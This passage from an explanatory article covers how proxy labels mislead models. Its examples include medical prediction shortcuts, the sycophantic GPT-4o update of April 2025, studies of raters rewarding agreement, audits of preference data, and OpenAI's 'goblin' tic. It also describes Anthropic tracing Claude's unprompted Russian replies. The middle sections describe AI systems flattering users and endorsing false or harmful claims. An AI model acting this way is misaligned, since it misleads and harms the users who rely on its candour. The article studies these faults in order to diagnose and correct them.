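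D'Amour also explains a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses a randomised trial. Some cases, chosen at random, go to a decision-maker who gets AI advice, and the rest go to one who doesn't. Because a human makes every final decision, such a trial is easier to justify than one that randomises treatment. The recorded outcomes are enough to work out whether the advice improved decisions. They give only a range for how well the AI would perform alone, but that range is narrower than either group of cases would give by itself.

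Treatment decisions can leave some patients' outcomes permanently unknown, as in the predictions of neurological recovery studied in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026). The paper applies ordinary accuracy measures to patients whose outcomes are certain and uses experts' guesses for the rest. The guesses are imperfect, but leaving those patients out would mean testing the model on an unrepresentative group.

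### Heart models that ranked untested patients backwards

Selective labels can be misleading as well as incomplete. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes three models trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict which emergency patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery. This label existed only for patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries.

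The models' AUCs ranged from 0.740 to 0.770 among the catheterised patients. For patients doctors had not tested, the researchers checked the predictions against major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days, and the AUCs ranged from 0.381 to 0.478. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so patients the models rated as safer tended to have more of these events.

The explanation starts from the fact that some heart disease leaves no sign on an ECG. Suppose that 5% of patients with a normal ECG have such hidden disease. Alerted by symptoms or blood tests, doctors send 60% of them for the invasive test, but only 3% of the healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease among the tested patients are

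(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.60 / 0.03) ≈ 1.05

which is a probability of about 51%. Among the untested patients, the odds are (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.40 / 0.97) ≈ 0.022, or about 2%. A model trained on the tested patients learns, correctly for them, that a normal ECG goes with a high chance of disease. It then raises the alarm about untested patients with normal ECGs, who are mostly fine.

The two sets of AUCs are not directly comparable because the researchers had to use a different outcome for the untested patients. A second experiment avoids this problem by evaluating several models on the same untested patients and the same outcome. Models trained to detect three kinds of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest scores from this model, 34.3% had a major event,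 compared with 5.7% among the tenth with the highest scores.

Schubert and colleagues recommend predicting conditions that the model's inputs can reveal and evaluating models on patients whom doctors did not choose to test. In a simulation, they also tried a statistical correction that gave more weight to tested patients who resembled the untested ones. The correction failed when the weights depended only on the model's inputs, but worked when they also reflected the other information behind the decision to test. A hospital using it would therefore need good records of why its doctors ordered each test.

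### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of an X-ray

The way people assemble a dataset can mislead a model even when every diagnosis in it is correct. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported neural networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the networks had learned to recognise where an image came from. In the worst case, all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguishes the sources also predicts the diagnosis.

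The researchers built a model representative of those in dozens of published studies, then audited hundreds of slight variations of it, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. They tested the models on held-out images from the original dataset and on a second dataset that represented new hospitals. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science school at the University of Washington, reports that performance stayed high on the first set but accuracy fell by half on the second. Models trained on the second dataset, whose images all came from one region, also did worse on outside data.

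To find the cause, the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. The maps often highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the letters marking the patient's left or right side. This was quite persuasive evidence of a problem, since no doctor would accept a printed letter as a sign of COVID-19. But Janizek warned that a model may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, with its problems becoming clear only over many images.

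Other shortcuts are harder to see on a map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts. These are properties of the whole image, so a map that highlights the lungs doesn't rule them out.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether saliency maps can warn doctors about individual mistakes. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and in Vietnam. Combining a model's confidence with a measure of how much its map concentrated on the chest never improved error detection by more than 0.011 in AUC over confidence alone. When one network's maps concentrated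 more on the chest, it made slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Vietnam.

In the same study, the networks still ranked patients well at the second American hospital, and they scored higher in Vietnam than at the original hospital, perhaps because the Vietnamese labels were cleaner. But the thresholds for raising an alarm transferred badly. One network caught 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the original hospital but only 0.8% at the second American one. A hospital that buys such a model should therefore test it on its own labelled images, at the threshold it plans to use.

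Testing at other hospitals would probably not have exposed the asthma rule, because doctors elsewhere also treat pneumonia patients with asthma aggressively. Chest drains cause a similar problem. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so at any hospital that uses drains, a network can score well by recognising patients who have already been treated. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Scoring the two groups separately exposed the shortcut.

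Pedersen and colleagues also attached probes to 17 points in a newer model, MedCLIP. In the later layers, the probes' confidence diverged between images with and without drains, which is consistent with a shortcut. But the final probe's AUC differed by only 0.028 between the two groups, and the researchers advise caution because of errors in the data. They checked five images without a collapsed lung that an automatic method had labelled drain-free, and found a drain in three.

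## User ratings that made ChatGPT flatter its users

Chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers. Like the hospital algorithm's bills, these ratings are a proxy label, because developers want answers that are good for the user but can only record whether somebody liked them. An answer people like can be very different from one that is good for them, as a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 showed. It was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them when it should have corrected or warned them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

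### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company saw the problem clearly. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

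OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published guidelines (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

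OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to the signals, but an invented example shows how a useful extra signal can do this. Let the total reward be

R = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × thumbs signal

Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. The combined score gives the thumbs signal weight w and the primary signal weight 1 − w. At w = 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.56. At w = 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. The order changes at w = 0.4, although each signal's scores stay the same. Someone inspecting only the finished chatbot could not look up w.

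The model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their feedback and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

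The A/B tests had the same weakness as testing the hospital algorithm on held-out patients. They counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they partly measured success by the signal that had helped cause the sycophancy. The offline evaluations did not depend on users' approval, but none tracked sycophancy. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics looked good.

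The evidence about the cause is weaker here than in the hospital case, where researchers retrained the predictor and changed only the label. Neither OpenAI statement describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, and the company said that several changes may have contributed.

### How strongly raters prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that raters reward sycophancy. The paper studied 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two responses from an AI assistant. GPT-4 labelled how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors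 that a response would be chosen. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had used another reward model to select each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. Human raters also became less reliable on harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up, and vanity can't explain their mistakes because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

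These results concern models from 2023, and newer work suggests that raters prefer agreement less strongly than many people assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They used a language model to grade how strongly each response in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Their main measure is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the response that agreed more, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

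| Dataset | Who rated | Gap in favour of agreeable responses | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website that compares models | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. The last column shows that visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured responses that endorsed bad moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured them. The datasets differ in their raters, conversations and instructions, so the comparison does not show which of these matters most.

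A weak preference can still have a large effect, because reinforcement learning repeatedly pushes the model toward higher-scoring answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process. If training maximises reward while keeping the model close to where it started, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

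π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here π_base is the model before this stage, r is the reward, β sets how strongly training favors high reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that when the user is wrong, raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 55% of the time. A standard reward model fitted to those choices scores agreement higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2β). A model that initially agreed with false claims 30% of the time will agree about 54% of the time at β = 5 and 76% at β = 10.

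A model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time reaches less than 3% at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost disappears when the starting model is already confident of the right answer. They also show that when β is large, a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can make sycophancy more common, even if corrections score higher on average. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising during this stage. Because their analysis defines sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief, a developer would need to know which users are wrong before applying the penalty.

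Sycophancy can also come from ratings by language models, which developers increasingly use to score answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 admirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on these rubrics wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, and 20 values chosen at random moved the rate in both directions.

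The same study found that how a model is deployed can cause sycophancy. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate of wrongful agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Changing the preference data would not remove the profile from the conversation. OpenAI had also seen cases in which stored memories of a user made sycophancy worse.

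### When people like advice that is bad for them

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of advice about personal conflicts separately from people's ratings of it. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but on average the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

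Next, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An experiment with invented conflicts gave similar results.

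A reward model trained on such ratings could predict them perfectly and still favour the worse advice. The experiment measured only people's intentions straight after the chat, and some of them may have been right not to apologise. Still, it is good evidence that users can immediately approve more of advice that benefits them less.

### How pooled ratings can favour the wrong answer

Even if every rater knows what is good for them and votes accordingly, pooling their votes can produce a reward model that favours a harmful answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute this to hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, most obviously the rater's identity. In their example, an assistant helps American students apply to college and learns from its customers' choices. Most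 customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

A standard reward model gives each answer a score u and assumes that raters prefer answer a to answer b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

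Training finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, these scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by the average share of comparisons each wins against the others. The ranking reflects how many raters prefer an answer, but not how much the choice matters to them.

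Suppose that answer A, compared with answer B, benefits 60% of raters by 1 and harms the other 40% by 5. Raters prefer A in 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Reinforcement learning will then make A more common, even though its average effect compared with B is harmful (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4).

The result can also depend on which other answers are in the dataset. If we add an answer C that is worse than B by 1 for everybody, the first group ranks the answers A, B, C, and the second group ranks them B, C, A. B wins an average of 70% of comparisons against the other two answers, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A still ranks above C, even though A's average effect is −1.4 and C's is −1.

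Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling produces a ranking that matches average benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The ranking can go wrong when some answers matter far more to some people than to others. Average benefit is also a disputable goal, because it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

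### Different raters, same reward model

Comparing the raters above with a second population, in which the large and small effects are swapped, also shows why nobody can find this fault in the reward model's weights.

| | Share who prefer A | Their gain from A | Loss to everyone else | Average effect of A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 60% | 1 | 5 | −1.4 | 0.41 |
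| Second population | 60% | 5 | 1 | +2.6 | 0.41 |

Both populations produce the same votes, and the same training run on the same votes produces the same weights. Favouring A is a mistake in the first population and sensible in the second. This meets the conditions of the same-weights test, so an auditor cannot tell from the reward model which population rated the answers, or whether the 40% are poor students, elderly patients or a random mix of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general limit: no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

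Inspection could still have been quite useful in the GPT-4o case. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with human-readable internal features. GPT-4o described each feature based on the texts that activated it, and the researchers checked whether the feature was associated with responses that people preferred. The features associated with preferred responses included one for privacy, respect and responsible communication and another for calculation and programming. With similar tools, an inspector might find a flattery feature in a reward model and see that it raises the score. Since OpenAI's guidelines discourage sycophancy, that would be strong evidence of outer misalignment.

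The flattery would therefore have been easier to recognise as a fault than the hospital algorithm's sensitivity to past bills. But an inspector would more likely find a broader feature, such as agreement with the user. A reward model can rightly score agreement highly if most of the users in its data were right. To tell whether it rewards agreement too often, the inspector would need to know which users were wrong. The inspector also cannot tell from the model whether the raters would stand by their choices after thinking them over or seeing how the advice turned out. Answering these questions requires an audit of the preference data, which can take several forms.

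### Describing what raters reward

The simplest way to audit preference data is to look for what the preferred responses have in common. A developer can test for known problems such as flattery or excessive length, but a list drawn up in advance will miss problems the developer didn't anticipate. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues adapted the sparse autoencoder to search preference data without such a list.

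The method converts the two responses in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder learns 32 features from these differences that capture how responses tend to differ, with about four active for any pair. A language model describes each feature after seeing examples of it. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

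Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found that raters often wanted opposite things. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In the comparisons behind this number, voters overwhelmingly chose unsafe answers over correct refusals of toxic requests. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had the opposite preference, and going along with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often mix datasets like these, which trains the reward model on contradictory preferences.

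The researchers also trained a small reward model on the Chatbot Arena data and tested whether it could pick the safe response from several options. It was right only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests.

The descriptions can mislead without the records behind them. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability reduced a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the conversations and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. An auditor without the conversations might instead conclude that the annotators didn't care about the environment, even though three-quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still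 learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

The method finds correlations, so it cannot establish why raters chose a response. Its features also capture only part of what predicts raters' choices, improving on guessing by about 67% as much as an ordinary reward model did. The method can detect a preference only if the two responses in a pair differ in the relevant way, so if both responses in every pair flatter the user equally, the data contain no evidence about whether raters prefer flattery.

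### Finding records that contradict each other

Another kind of audit looks for individual labels that are probably wrong. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched all 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF for such labels. They used an approximation of the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that divides the credit for a result among the members of a team. Computing the value exactly for a dataset would require retraining a model an enormous number of times, while the approximation takes much less computation and needs no training.

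For each comparison, they found the 15 others with the most similar prompts. They asked a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to predict which response the rater had preferred, first without help and then with one of the 15 as a worked example. The influence of example j on comparison i is

ΔLL(i, j) = log P(label i, given example j) − log P(label i)

A strongly negative value means that the example lowered the model's probability for the recorded label, which suggests that the two comparisons follow different standards. The researchers averaged these values for each comparison and flagged the 8,500 comparisons whose averages were most unusual for their neighbourhood. Unusually high averages were also suspicious, because they often belonged to labels that the model had given a very low probability without any example.

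Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger language model, then reviewed each flagged comparison together with the neighbour that contradicted it most. It confirmed a contradiction in 41% of these pairs and identified 3,873 flawed records. Some raters had preferred evasive answers, and others had chosen harmful instructions over a safe refusal. The flagged comparison itself was at fault 32.4% of the time, against 14.9% for random comparisons.

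Song and colleagues next trained Qwen3.5-9B on the dataset with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They tracked the model's loss, which measures how badly it fits the recorded choices. Always guessing 50–50 gives a loss of about 0.69.

| | Clean records | Confirmed contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at step 1,200 | 0.543 | 0.955 |
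| Share of recorded choices the model reproduced | 71% | 41% |

At step 100, the losses on the two groups were within 0.03 of each other. After that, the loss on the clean records kept falling, while the loss on the contradictory records rose. The model had learned the opposite of what the contradictory records' labels said, presumably because the rest of the dataset outweighed them.

Reversing or deleting the flawed records raised the model's accuracy on the original test set only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%, based on one full training run for each version of the data. The audit probably missed most of the flawed records. If the 14.9% rate among random comparisons holds for the whole dataset, about 24,000 records are flawed by the same standard, roughly six times as many as the audit identified.

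That standard is uncertain. Song and colleagues collected no new human judgements on the training data. When they audited the separate test set, they used three language models from different companies to judge the same pairs, and all three agreed on only 48% of them. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test set, but all three models agreed on only 38.

Looking for contradictions can also miss bad labels and flag good ones. If nearly all the raters like flattery, their labels will agree with one another and the flattering choices won't stand out. Labels from a minority of raters with different needs, meanwhile, may look like mistakes. In the college example, the label from a low-income student who wants to read about Pell Grants contradicts most of the neighbouring records. An auditor who changed that label to match them would make the reward model even worse for the people it already serves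 badly.

### Recording who rated

Recording who made each comparison would help distinguish minority preferences from mistakes. Community Alignment includes an identifier for each annotator, which allowed Movva and colleagues to measure how much preferences varied between people. Annotators as a whole strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. A developer can safely let users choose their own formatting, but tailoring political content to each user could trap people in echo chambers. Somebody therefore has to decide which differences in preference the model should follow.

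An identifier is not enough if different people also ask different questions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and like detailed answers full of technical terms. If users rate answers to their own prompts, a reward model may learn to score such answers highly for everyone who asks about medicine. This is confounding, as in the pneumonia data. Developers can reduce it by recording relevant facts about raters and assigning some prompts to raters at random, so that laypeople also rate the specialised answers.

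Where nobody kept such records, a developer can at least look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. The share of variation that the answers themselves explain is

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within an answer's range)

A low r² suggests that something outside the text is influencing the ratings. In a test on HH-RLHF, where some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, one version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined without marking which was which. The hidden difference lowered r², but a low r² does not identify the groups, and it can also occur when raters are merely inconsistent.

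Complete records of who gave each rating would solve only part of the earlier problem. An auditor could see that 40% of raters preferred B and find out who they were, but couldn't tell from the votes whether those people lose 1 or 5 when the model gives answer A. To find out, the developer has to ask them how much the choice matters to them, or follow what happens afterwards.

### Rating a sample again

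The most direct way to learn whether raters would stand by their choices is to have people judge some of the comparisons again under better conditions, such as more time, relevant expertise and permission to look things up, which Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers lacked. A random sample of about 900 comparisons is enough to estimate a reversal rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points. If reversals are much more common where the original rater picked the more flattering response, the original ratings were probably biased toward flattery.

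Re-rating by experts should work well for factual questions. It is less reliable for advice about a quarrel with a friend, because careful judges may disagree and there may be no expert to ask. Cheng and colleagues used Reddit votes and professional columnists as their human standard, and acknowledge that these probably reflect American norms. A second rating is also only an opinion about the text, so it doesn't measure the effects of the advice.

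Following users for longer would come closer to the intended target, but only if the developer measures the right outcome. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which should filter out flattery that users soon tire of. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to return to it, so a developer who measured success by trust or repeat visits could still reward sycophancy.

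## Two odd habits traced to faults in training: goblins and replies in Russian

Researchers had studied flattery for years before the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI could have tested for it, but nobody had thought to test for mentions of goblins. In 2026, OpenAI explained why its models kept mentioning them, and Anthropic explained why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered some English messages in Russian. Both companies started with a habit that people could see and traced it back to the training records, but only Anthropic looked inside the model along the way.

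### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs of the goblin habit to November 2025. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors and asked colleagues to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

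Mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore higher with Nerdy than without it by a factor of

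(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. The playful system prompt explains some of the difference, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more about fantasy games. But neither readily explains why mentions kept rising from one release to the next, so the company suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

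### Comparing rewards on the same task

Reinforcement learning typically produces several scored outputs for the same task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Keeping the task the same matters because goblins are more likely to come up in some tasks than in others. If fairy tales generally score higher than tax advice, mentioning goblins will appear to raise the score even when the scoring ignores them.

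Suppose a model explains eight times why a program keeps crashing. The two answers that mention gremlins score 0.74 on average and the other six score 0.66, so the uplift for gremlins on this task is 0.08. An auditor can repeat this calculation for every task and reward signal. In OpenAI's audit, the signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned creatures, and the uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets.

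OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. A fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the datasets are reasonably independent.

Whether the signal rewarded the word itself is less clear. Answers with goblins may be livelier in other ways, and a reward for playfulness could score them higher for that reason. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again would distinguish between the two explanations, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a test. Training would have made goblins more common in either case, because it makes everything in a high-scoring answer more probable.

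### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions were in other responses. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Suppose goblins start at 78 mentions per 10,000 Nerdy responses and 1 per 10,000 others, and both rates double. The rate in other responses is still only 2 per 10,000, but those responses were 39 times as numerous, so they account for a third of all mentions.

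With the Nerdy prompt, the habit was outer misalignment because the reward favoured something OpenAI had not intended. Without the prompt, that reward did not apply, and the model had carried the habit over from the condition where it was rewarded, which is closer to inner misalignment. The parallel rise is good evidence for this transfer, though another factor affecting both conditions could also have caused it.

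One possible cause is that developers often use a model's outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins, goblins become more frequent, and the outputs are then used for fine-tuning. For example, if reinforcement learning raises the share of outputs with goblins from 1% to 2%, and those outputs train the next model, that model starts at about 2%. The same reward could then raise the share to 4%.

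The loop also makes the cause harder to trace. Once the fine-tuning examples contain goblins, a model can learn to mention them by imitation alone. An auditor who compared rewards for such a model might find that no reward signal favoured goblins.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI later found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

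For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words. Such a filter needs some judgement, because a plain search for a word like "frog" would also remove questions about pond life.

OpenAI instead gave GPT-5.5 an instruction not to mention goblins or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, and the public learned of it before OpenAI's explanation appeared, from a file that the company had posted on GitHub as part of Codex's open-source code, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back.

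### Replies in Russian to messages in English

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, describes earlier versions of the model that sometimes switched to Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. In one example, the model answered in Russian to a distressed user who was writing at three in the morning, drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

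When researchers examined the model's activations token by token, they found signs of Russian at the word "next", well before the mention of vodka, which suggests that the vodka didn't trigger the Russian reply. They used a tool that turned activations into English sentences. The system card calls it an activation oracle, and it was apparently an early form of the natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described in May.

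### Turning an activation into text and back

Nobody has a correct description of an activation to check a new one against. A natural language autoencoder gets around this by testing whether a second model can recover the activation from the description alone. It works as follows:

1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network. They scale h to length 1.
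2. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token. It writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
3. Another copy, called the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, without the original text, and computes an activation ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward −‖h − ĥ‖².

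Untrained copies cannot do this, because a verbaliser that has never received an activation in place of a token writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both copies on these descriptions. A penalty in the later training keeps the verbaliser's writing close to this readable style.

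The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of ĥ) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

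The method has a practical advantage over a probe because someone puzzled by a conversation can read the descriptions without first thinking to check for Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an answer to a question about Russian, because the question suggests an answer.

They also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that Claude planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation at the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

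### From a guess about the user to faulty examples

For the late-night message, the tool's description at the word "sitting" included "broken English, likely translated from Russian". Anthropic checked this independently with a sparse autoencoder, in which a feature for Russia became active at "next", the word where Russian first appeared in the tool's descriptions. In another check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the vodka in the message with champagne, and the model still answered in Russian.

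They then examined five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the descriptions in each for names of languages. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, long before the model wrote a word of it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbaliser was not just naming foreign languages at random.

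The model seemed to be searching for the user's "real" first language. The researchers suspected it had learned this from faulty supervised fine-tuning examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They then found training data that matched this description.

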